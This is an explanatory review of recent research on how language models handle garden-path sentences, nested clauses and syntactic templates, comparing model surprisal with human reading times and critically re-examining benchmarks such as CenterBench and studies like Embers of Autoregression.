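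Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked for the same effect in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. After each sentence, Ding measured how strongly a model favored an object in the next one, as in "While the nurse washed the baby," over a new clause beginning with *the baby*. This preference, *L*, is the logarithm of the odds. To rule out effects of the comma or the verb alone, Ding varied both, as Futrell and colleagues did, with *slept* as the verb that cannot take an object:

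residue = [*L*(hunted, no comma) − *L*(slept, no comma)] − [*L*(hunted, comma) − *L*(slept, comma)]

In the main experiment, the residue was positive in all 22 models that Ding tested and averaged 0.72, so the misreading roughly doubled the odds of an object in the next sentence. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

One explanation is that these models process each word without access to the later ones. By the time *ran* appears, they have already represented *the deer* as the object of *hunted*, and that representation doesn't change. The models can still use it when processing later words, along with newer representations that reflect the correct structure. Ding tested this explanation by replacing the representations of *the deer*, and almost all of the residue disappeared in the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

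This evidence does not depend on which answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" one considers right, but it concerns the next sentence, not the model's answers about the first one. GPT-5 usually answered correctly when it reasoned at length, but a model could do that and still retain a trace of the wrong reading.

### Predicting how long people take to read

The other shortcoming concerns the use of language models to explain human reading. A model that gives *ran* a fairly high probability after "While the man hunted the deer" has predicted the sentence well. But people find *ran* very hard to process at that point, and the model's probabilities give little sign of this difficulty.

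According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the time a word takes to process rises in proportion to its surprisal, so every halving of the word's probability should add the same number of milliseconds. Researchers need a language model to test this because they can't measure very low probabilities by asking people to guess the next word. Even a thousand guesses could not reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, although the theory predicts a clear difference in reading time.

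On ordinary text, such as news articles and novels, the theory works well, and words with higher surprisal do take longer to read. Difficult structures are rare in such text, however, so a theory could do well on it and still be wrong about garden paths. Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a large set of controlled sentences, the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark. It has 24 items for each of three kinds of garden path, and the words in parentheses appear only in the control version:

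- **Reduced relative:** "The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm"
- **Object or subject:** "When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm"
- **Object or clause:** "The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm"

In each case, *remained* rules out the more natural reading. Two thousand people read the sentences on a screen, pressing a key to reveal each word and hide the one before it. The time between key presses was the reading time. The participants also read ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate how much time each bit of surprisal adds. They then applied that rate to the garden paths:

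predicted slowing = milliseconds per bit × (surprisal in the garden path − surprisal in the control)

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for reduced relatives. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher in the garden path than in the control, and each bit added about 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds. People slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds over *remained* and the next two words, nearly 40 times as much. At the same rate, predicting a 300-millisecond slowdown would require a surprisal difference of 150 bits.

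Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, put the predicted slowing in the same results at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the slowing observed in people. The ratio depends on the kind of garden path and the method of calculation, but the prediction is far too small either way. People also slowed down most on reduced relatives and least on sentences like "The girl found the lamb remained calm," and the predictions did not reproduce this order.

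One possible explanation is that people's expectations differ from the models' probabilities, in which case better estimates of those expectations might bring surprisal theory's predictions into line with the data. Another is that the theory leaves out something, such as the work of repairing a misread sentence. Several studies from 2026 test these explanations.

### Whether models keep too many readings open

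A garden-path sentence may be less surprising to a model than to a person because the model gives weight to more interpretations at once. Someone who has settled on the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb can't fit *remained* into the sentence, but a model that still gives some weight to the reading in which somebody fed the lamb to the girl can assign the word a higher probability.

Timkey and colleagues tested this with models that build explicit parse trees as they read, which let them limit how many trees a model kept after each word. They trained 20 models and varied the limit from 1 to 1,000. The predicted slowing was generally largest when the limit was between 2 and 10 trees, as the hypothesis suggests. It was smallest when the limit was one, apparently because the single tree a model kept was often poor for the control sentences too.

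Even the largest predicted slowdowns were far too small. The researchers then removed every tree with the correct reading, leaving the models with only the wrong one when they reached *remained*. Surprisal at that word was still too low, and the predicted slowdown was too small by orders of magnitude. The number of readings available to the models therefore cannot be the main problem.

### What eye movements add

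When people press a key for each word, each measured time combines several stages of reading. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a camera to track the eyes of 368 people as they read the same items as whole sentences. The researchers could then separate cases where a reader moved on to the next word from cases where the reader looked back. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from six families of models and two versions designed to imitate limited human memory.

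The table gives the difference between garden paths and controls, averaged over the three kinds of sentence, and the closest prediction by any of the main models.

| Measure | People, word that rules out the reading | Closest prediction | People, next word | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time when the reader moves on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the reader looks back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
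| Extra time before getting past the word, when the reader looks back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept moving forward, surprisal predicted most of the slowing. The main exception was the word after the critical one in reduced relatives, where people slowed by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2's surprisal predicted 11. The large shortfall came when readers went back to earlier words. This fits the idea that surprisal accounts for the routine slowing at an unexpected word but not for the time it takes to notice and repair a mistake.

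The failure might also come from the theory's assumption that each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, if very surprising words slow readers disproportionately. To check this, Timkey and colleagues compared words with the same surprisal in ordinary sentences and garden paths. When GPT-2 assigned a word 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who looked back from the next word took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden paths. No formula based only on these surprisal values can predict both times, because it would give the same answer for each.

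Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so they matched human reading times less well. The largest had 12 billion parameters, so the study did not directly test today's much larger models. Still, the trend shows that getting better at predicting text can make a model worse at predicting how hard people find a sentence. Wrong answers to comprehension questions are a different problem, since the strongest models generally do best on those questions when they have time to reason.

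### Models trained to match human reading

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model could produce the right surprisals. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the reading times from Huang and colleagues' experiment so that the models' surprisals would predict how long people took. They then tested the models on held-out sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words in the critical region.

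The fine-tuned models captured readers' slowing on the new sentences. They also predicted reading times in ordinary text better than before and kept their general language abilities. Training on one kind of garden path helped with the others. The earlier failures therefore do not prove that surprisal can never account for garden-path slowing.

It is less clear that people's expectations resemble those of the fine-tuned models. The models were trained on the same reading times that the theory is supposed to explain, so any extra time people spent reinterpreting a sentence could be counted as surprisal. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask what evidence could refute the theory if researchers can adjust the probabilities in this way. They also trained the models on average times from the key-press experiment, which do not distinguish readings with and without a look back.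 A test on the eye-tracking data would show whether the fine-tuned models can reproduce that difference.

### Measuring the change in structure

Instead of adjusting the probabilities of words, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measure how much a new word changes a model's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. If *q*(*y*) is the probability of a structure *y* before the word and *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, the size of the change is

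*D*<sub>α</sub> = (1 / (α − 1)) × log₂ Σ *p*(*y*) × (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))<sup>α − 1</sup>, summed over all structures *y*

The number α controls how much weight the most likely structures get. If the correct structure has a probability of 5% before *remained* and 100% after it, the change is log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, for any α. The word *table* has high surprisal after "The dog chased the," but the change in structure is close to zero because the word fits the structure that the reader already expects.

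Zhou and colleagues calculated this measure with a parser and compared it with ordinary surprisal on Huang and colleagues' data. It was the only measure they tested that ranked the three kinds of garden path in the same order as people's reading times. When they estimated its effect from ordinary sentences alone, it predicted more slowing than surprisal did, but still left most of people's extra reading time unexplained. Within each kind of garden path, it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences were hardest.

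## Nested clauses with plausible and implausible meanings

Unlike a garden-path sentence, whose opening words support the wrong structure, a nested sentence can be hard even when its structure is never in doubt. The reader has to match several nouns with verbs that come much later. Knowledge of the world can make the matching easier. If a sentence mentions a dog, a cat and something that meowed, the reader can guess that the cat meowed without working out the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests how much language models depend on such guesses, using nested sentences about likely and absurd events.

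### Reading a nested sentence

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one level of center embedding, or nesting, because *that the dog chased* stands between the subject, *the cat*, and its verb, *meowed*. Each further level adds a noun to the first part of the sentence and a verb to the second. Here is an example with two levels:

"The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over."

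1. The nouns *bicycle*, *car* and *truck* come first, and all three are still waiting for a verb.
2. The first verb, *hit*, goes with the latest noun, *truck*. What the truck hit is the noun before it, the car.
3. The next verb, *bumped*, goes with the latest noun that still has no verb, which is *car*. The car bumped the bicycle.
4. *Fell over* goes with the only noun left, *bicycle*.

In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over," the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. A sentence with *n* levels of nesting has *n* + 1 nouns and *n* + 1 verbs. The first noun goes with the last verb, the second noun with the second-to-last verb, and so on. Matching each verb to the nearest noun works only for the innermost pair.

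### Rotating the verbs

CenterBench, a benchmark by Madhusudan and colleagues, has 360 sentences, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each of six levels. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences from lists of common animals, occupations and vehicles. For the implausible ones, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 list verbs typical of each noun. A program then gave each noun the verbs of the next noun in the sentence, and gave the last noun the verbs of the first.

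| Noun | Typical verb | Verb after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle | pedaled past | taxied |
| airplane | taxied | whistled at |
| train | whistled at | pedaled past |

The result is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied." In this sentence, the train pedaled past the airplane, the airplane whistled at the bicycle, and the bicycle taxied.

The rule for pairing nouns with verbs is the same in both halves of the benchmark, so a model that uses only sentence structure should do equally well on both. A model that pairs each verb with its most likely subject would get many plausible sentences right, but it would get every pair in the implausible ones wrong, because each verb's usual subject is always a different noun in the same sentence. The role-reversal sentences from brain-response experiments create a similar conflict between structure and plausibility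 within a single clause.

CenterBench asks six questions about each noun, which makes 9,720 in total. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", they include the following.

| Group | Type | Question | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Action | What did the mailman do? | startle the dog |
| Easy | Agent | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Medium | Count | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
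| Medium | Nested dependency | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
| Hard | Causal sequence | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | Chain consequence | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

### Results with and without thinking

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They ran Claude and Gemini with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives Claude's accuracy on the easy questions.

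| Levels of nesting | No thinking, plausible | No thinking, implausible | Thinking, plausible | Thinking, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without thinking, Claude lost about 18 points between levels 1 and 6 on plausible sentences and 52 points on implausible ones. With thinking, the gap between the two at level 6 shrank from 37.9 points to 2.7. Claude could therefore pair seven nouns with seven verbs in an absurd sentence if it worked through them one at a time. One of its published reasoning traces starts with the innermost clause and moves outward, as in the bicycle example.

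Thinking helped the other models less. At level 6, Gemini's gap on the easy questions fell from 21.9 points to 10.1. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 20.7 points, compared with 25.5 for DeepSeek-V3.

Some of the remaining errors seem to come from following word associations instead of sentence structure. In one sentence with seven vehicles, the bicycle orbits an ambulance. Asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around", which is what the ambulance did. In another sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights. Gemini's reasoning attributed this action to a police officer who also appears in the sentence, and it then declined to answer because it could find nobody who had read the mailman his rights. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 named the teacher.

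### Results by type of question

The models' advantage on plausible sentences was mostly limited to the easy questions. The next table gives this gap for each question type, averaged over the three models without thinking. The causal-sequence figure is calculated from the scores for each group of questions.

| Question type | Plausible minus implausible |
|---|---|
| Action | 27.6 points |
| Agent | 15.1 points |
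| Causal sequence | about 9 points |
| Count | 5.0 points |
| Nested dependency | 1.8 points |
| Chain consequence | −5.6 points |

The small gap on nested dependencies is surprising, because these questions seem to need the same pairing of nouns and verbs as the easy ones, plus another step. A shortcut may explain it. In the bicycle sentence, the entity that was hit is the car, and the car bumped something, so the answer is *bumped*, the verb right after *hit*. The same holds for every sentence in the benchmark, so a model can find the question's verb in the sentence and answer with the next verb, which works equally well in both halves.

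The models scored higher on chain-consequence questions about implausible sentences (20.4%) than plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers when they should have followed the chain of events. However, the target answer for the first noun in every sentence is "none", because nothing happens after its action. These questions make up 180 of the 810 chain-consequence questions in each half, so always answering "none" would score 22%, higher than the models did on either half. If implausible sentences made the models answer "none" slightly more often, that alone could explain the higher score on those sentences.

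The questions themselves may also explain much of the low scores on hard questions. On plausible sentences with one level of nesting, Claude scored 99.2% on easy questions but only 44.5% on hard ones. It could clearly identify the mailman as the one who startled the dog. Madhusudan and colleagues instructed the models to answer "none" when nothing further followed from an entity's involvement. But "none" is also the target answer for the dog, even though the dog barked and a model could reasonably count that as a consequence.

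### Cases where thinking lowered scores

Thinking made some results worse, mainly on sentences with little nesting. On medium questions about implausible sentences, Claude's score fell from 95.0% to 82.5% at level 1 and from 76.1% to 66.1% at level 2. Its scores on the plausible versions barely changed. Gemini's scores on easy questions at level 1 also fell, by 17 points for plausible sentences and 10 points for implausible ones.

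Madhusudan and colleagues attribute some of these errors to overthinking. Their example is the counting question for "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case." The answer key gives three entities, but with thinking, all three companies' models answered four because they counted the case. Counting it is a reasonable reading of "distinct entities", and the study's main text describes four as the correct answer.

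This ambiguity may also explain why Claude's losses were mostly in the implausible half. The rotated verbs often include a noun, as in *delivered mail to*, *read rights to* and *prescribed medicine to*. A model that reasons carefully about whether mail is an entity will lose points on these sentences more often than on the plausible ones. At level 6, thinking removed most of Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences on easy questions, but it created a 13.1-point gap on medium questions, where plausible sentences had no advantage before.

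### The reported gap of 26.8 points

The study's abstract reports median gaps of up to 26.8 percentage points, much larger than the average gaps calculated from its accuracy tables with all six question types weighted equally.

| Model, no thinking | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Reported median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.7 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 26.8 |
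| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 14.6 |

At level 6, the average gap is between 9 and 13 points. Claude has the largest reported median gap, but its average gap over all levels, 7.7 points, is the smallest of the three.

Madhusudan and colleagues describe the 26.8 as the median of 36 separate gaps for Claude, one for each combination of level and question type. Claude's published scores make a median that high almost impossible, even though a median can differ a great deal from an average. The scores group the question types in pairs, which gives 18 gaps with a median of about 2.5 points. Only four of the 18 are above 10 points, all on easy questions. For the median of the 36 gaps to be 26.8, about half would have to be at least that large, and the other half would have to average around −11 points to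 bring the overall average down to 7.7. Even on chain consequences, the only type with a reversed gap overall, implausible sentences had an average advantage of just 5.6 points.

The figure is more likely to be the difference between two medians. The accompanying chart shows how scores are distributed in each half of the benchmark. A model might score 20%, 60% and 90% on three types of question about plausible sentences, and 15%, 30% and 85% on the implausible versions. The gaps are 5, 30 and 5 points, so the median gap is 5 points, but the median scores are 60% and 30%, which differ by 30 points.

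The averages also do not support the claim that the gap grows with every level. For Claude and Gemini, it grew until about level 4 and changed little after that. DeepSeek's gap was already 11.2 points at level 2. The study does clearly show a large effect on simple questions about who did what when sentences have three or more levels.

### Differences other than plausibility

Even that effect might not come entirely from plausibility, because the two halves differ in wording as well as meaning. GPT-4 mostly used short, common verbs such as *saw* and *chased* in the plausible sentences. The rotated verbs are often rarer or longer, and several in a row can be hard to separate, as in the implausible sentence that ends "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared."

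The rotation also changes how often the paired words occur together in ordinary text. *Mailman* often appears near *delivered mail* and seldom near *prescribed medicine*. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that co-occurrence is part of what makes a sentence plausible, and cite earlier research in which it was the best predictor of people's plausibility ratings. The reply is fair if the question is only whether models use something other than syntax, but it does not help distinguish a model that has learned what mailmen do from one that has learned only which words appear together, or address the problem of rare and long verbs.

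A third set of sentences could separate these explanations. The researchers already had typical verbs for every noun, so they could have left out the rotation and generated sentences such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train whistled at strafed pedaled." This sentence has the same nouns as the implausible example and verbs from the same list, but each verb suits its noun. If models did as badly on such sentences as on the rotated ones, the vocabulary would be the cause.

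The scoring also differed between the two halves. The researchers checked the automatic scores by hand for the whole plausible half and corrected the mistakes, many of which involved correct but incomplete answers about actions. They report no such check for the easy questions in the implausible half, where longer verbs give a model more chances to leave something out. The effect is probably small, since only 1.05% of the scores in the plausible half were wrong. The error rate would have to be many times higher to explain a gap of 38 points.

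The comparison with people is too small to show whether they rely on plausibility in the same way as models. Each of 24 volunteers read one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns. Three people read each of the eight sentences, so every human score comes from 18 answers about a single sentence. Accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at one, two, three and four levels of nesting. Madhusudan and colleagues take the uneven scores as a sign that people process these sentences differently from models. But people are unlikely to find four levels of nesting easier than three, so the rise from 39% to 72% probably reflects which sentences the researchers picked.

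### Whether models had the help that people get

Daniel Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) found much better results on nested sentences. It asked models which noun did what in sentences with one to four levels of nesting. Madhusudan and colleagues report that GPT-4 stayed accurate up to three or four levels, and Amouyal and colleagues describe the models' performance as almost perfect when the prompt included examples. Hardt did not vary plausibility, so his results do not show whether the models would have done as well on absurd sentences. CenterBench gave models detailed rules for wording their answers but no solved examples. Nobody has yet combined the two designs to test whether examples would close the gap between plausible and implausible sentences.

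Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested subject-verb agreement in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* They compared the probabilities that models gave to singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". Versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were nearly perfect on the inner verb, *holds*. When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance for some combinations of singular and plural nouns.

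When a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", all the GPT-2 models preferred the incorrect *hold* to *holds* more often than not. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, *are*, even though it is farther from its subject, so distance alone does not explain the errors. People in an earlier experiment also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was more brittle than people's.

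Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison was unequal because people in such experiments get instructions and the models had received none. He gave two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, either two or eight example sentences before each test item. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved considerably with eight examples. Lappin (2026) reviews the exchange in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

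Chinchilla is also much larger than GPT-2, so its advantage over the models in the 2022 study cannot be attributed to the examples alone. But the improvement from two examples to eight occurred within the same models, which shows that the prompt made a difference. Lampinen's point also applies to CenterBench's hard questions. The models were told that "none" was a possible answer, but a few solved examples would have made it clearer when to give it. Missing examples are a less obvious explanation for the gap on the easy questions, since the models received the same instructions for both halves.

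Lappin attributes the models' success on agreement to memory. A model keeps direct access to every earlier word in its context, while people find it harder to connect a noun and a verb as the text between them gets longer and more complex. This explains why models can do better than people on deep nesting, but not why Claude did so much worse on implausible sentences when it answered without thinking. A sentence with six levels of nesting has the same number of nouns to connect to later verbs whether its meaning is plausible or implausible.

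No published CenterBench results cover the models of late 2026. The newest results on center embedding come from the seven-structure study by Amouyal and colleagues, in which GPT-5 and o3 were nearly perfect on double-embedded sentences. The study's questions about these sentences are always about the innermost clause, where the noun and its verb are side by side, so they do not test the outer noun-verb pairs on which earlier models made mistakes.

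## Sentence templates and text probability as shortcuts in general-purpose models

BERT learned the overlap heuristic from one dataset, MNLI, where the heuristic usually gave the right label. Several studies have found that general-purpose models also link the form of a request with a particular subject or kind of answer, even though they train on many datasets and far more text, which might be expected to reduce the effect of quirks in any one dataset. The most general explanation proposed is that a model trained to predict text produces probable answers more readily than improbable ones, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

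### How a template becomes a clue to a subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Mozart buried?" both have the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) searched for sequences of four to eight parts of speech.

A template is a clue to a subject if it is much more common in texts on that subject than in the training data as a whole. Suppose 4% of the questions in a dataset are about geography, and a template occurs in 40% of the geography questions but only 2% of all questions. Then 0.40 × 0.04 / 0.02, or 80%, of the questions with that template are about geography. A model could use the template to guess the subject without working out what the question means.

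Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, deliberately created such links. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own template. They then tested the models on five versions of each sentence. The model had to supply the missing name at the end or, in the paraphrase, the second of two names.

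| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Words with similar meanings, same template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Words with opposite meanings, same template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Paraphrase | New template, same meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |
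| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |

The researchers' main illustration is the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" It is meaningless but has the same template as "Where is Paris located?", and a model still answered "France." The template could have prompted this answer, but so could the word *Paris* alone, which often appears near *France*. To separate these explanations, they also put each name into wording that appeared in the training data only with another type of fact. A model that relied on the name alone would do equally well with either wording.

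The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. "Own" means the wording for the fact's own type, and "other" means the wording for a different type.

| Version | 1B, own | 1B, other | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
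| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell 41 to 54 points when the template belonged to another type of fact, so the models had not simply memorized which names go together. Larger models did better on paraphrases of the right type, but they lost at least as much accuracy as smaller models with templates for other types of fact.

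The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical of the disfluent results. With random words in the familiar template, none of the fine-tuned models gave the expected answer more than 28% of the time. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, however, reports that the models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense.

The high antonym scores are also weaker evidence than they look. In the example, two opposites cancel out. A place that lacks detachment from France is attached to it, so "France" still completes the sentence sensibly.

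The losses with other templates have a similar problem. Shaib and colleagues kept the wording neutral to avoid revealing the subject, so the template was often the only sign of which fact they wanted. In one case, the model completed "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "England," which counted as wrong because the target was "London." The experiment clearly shows that models can learn what a template stands for, but even a model that understood the sentence perfectly could have missed the target.

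### Templates in models already in use

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned themselves. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions by inserting the items into fixed wordings. The tasks included NLI and judging the sentiment of short messages. For each item, they classed the wordings that led a model to the right answer as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. The next table shows accuracy after they replaced words in these wordings with synonyms.

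| Model | Sentiment, familiar | Sentiment, unfamiliar | NLI, familiar | NLI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

Most of the gaps are large, but the sorting method would produce a gap in any model that does worse on some wordings than others. If a model fails on an instruction because it is confusing, the method counts the instruction as unfamiliar, and a version with synonyms is likely to be confusing too. On NLI items with familiar wordings, GPT-4o scored 89% when random words replaced the originals, twice its score with synonyms. Templates can't easily explain this difference, because both versions keep the template.

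Only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models. They also found that links between templates and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Tracing a shortcut to its training examples

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) provides stronger evidence about causes, because Murray, Qi and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect. They studied post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their test case was Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all the data.

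About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples teach it to reject questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to reject true premises in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had invented it. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions with true premises and correct answers, made this mistake less frequent, and the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. As with the counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, a more balanced set of examples weakened the shortcut without removing the intended ability.

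A second experiment changed only the format of the questions. Tülu 3's training data include data-extraction tasks that use headings such as "Context:" and have very short answers. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, hardly changed, so the new format had not made the questions harder in themselves.

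Commercial models make similar mistakes. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for prompts that provoke such behavior, which returned 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of its prompts, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 9%.

These figures are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, because the search selects prompts that cause failures. However, rewording the prompts reduced the failures only slightly, so they did not depend on a particular phrasing. The researchers traced the causes in Tülu 3 but could not do so for the commercial models, whose training data are secret. All of these models have successors, for which no comparable results exist.

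### Why probable answers should be easier

Each of these shortcuts depends on a pattern in particular training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start instead from the pretraining task that language models share, next-word prediction, also called autoregression. The researchers, whose first author also led the HANS study, predicted that models would do better when a task is common in text and when the correct output is probable. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

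Their argument about outputs uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each possible output is proportional to a product:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor is how likely the input would be if the output were correct. The second is how likely the output is as text, regardless of the input.

The second factor should not matter in decoding a cipher. The cipher rot-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja." If a message about building a bridge ends in "of their bjy," the last word must be "owl," however odd that is. For a perfect decoder, *P*("bjy" | "own") is zero, so the product is zero however probable "own" is in that sentence.

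A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly assigns a small probability to "own" being encoded as "bjy." Suppose it treats "bjy" as 100 times more likely to be the encoding of "owl" than of "own," but the rest of the sentence makes "own" 1,000 times more probable than "owl." The model will then favor "own" by ten to one. If it gets better at the cipher and the first ratio rises to 10,000, it will favor "owl" by ten to one. The bias toward probable text therefore shows up in the answer only when the model is uncertain about the task, and a more skilled model can answer correctly while still having the bias.

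McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem that models are trained to solve. They expect a trained model's behavior to resemble the solution, but they do not claim that the model carries out the calculation. They also claim only that improbable tasks are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

### GPT-4 and the cipher

To test the prediction, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode three sets of rot-13 messages. The most probable set consisted of 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of those altered sentences. The encoded messages were about equally improbable in all three sets, so only the probability of the answer differed.

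GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. When the researchers changed one word of a normal sentence to a similar but unlikely word, both models, as predicted, restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl," "others" for "otters" and "big" for "beige."

The frequency of the task had an even larger effect. Of the 25 possible shifts, those of 1, 3 and 13 places are by far the most common in online text. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though a shift of 2 is no harder for anyone who knows the method.

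The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 put a reversed list of words back in order 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) gives a counting example from the same research. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29, a number that people write less often.

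Input probability mattered less, as predicted. In rot-13 encoding, GPT-4 scored 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

Some mistakes had another cause. In one message, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption," a much rarer word, evidently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding.

### What changed with reasoning models

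These results come from 2023 models that answered without reasoning at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. When it had to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, it scored 99.9%, compared with 100% for the more usual task of using first letters. GPT-4 had scored 3% on second letters and 76% on first letters. The gap returned only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in the list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

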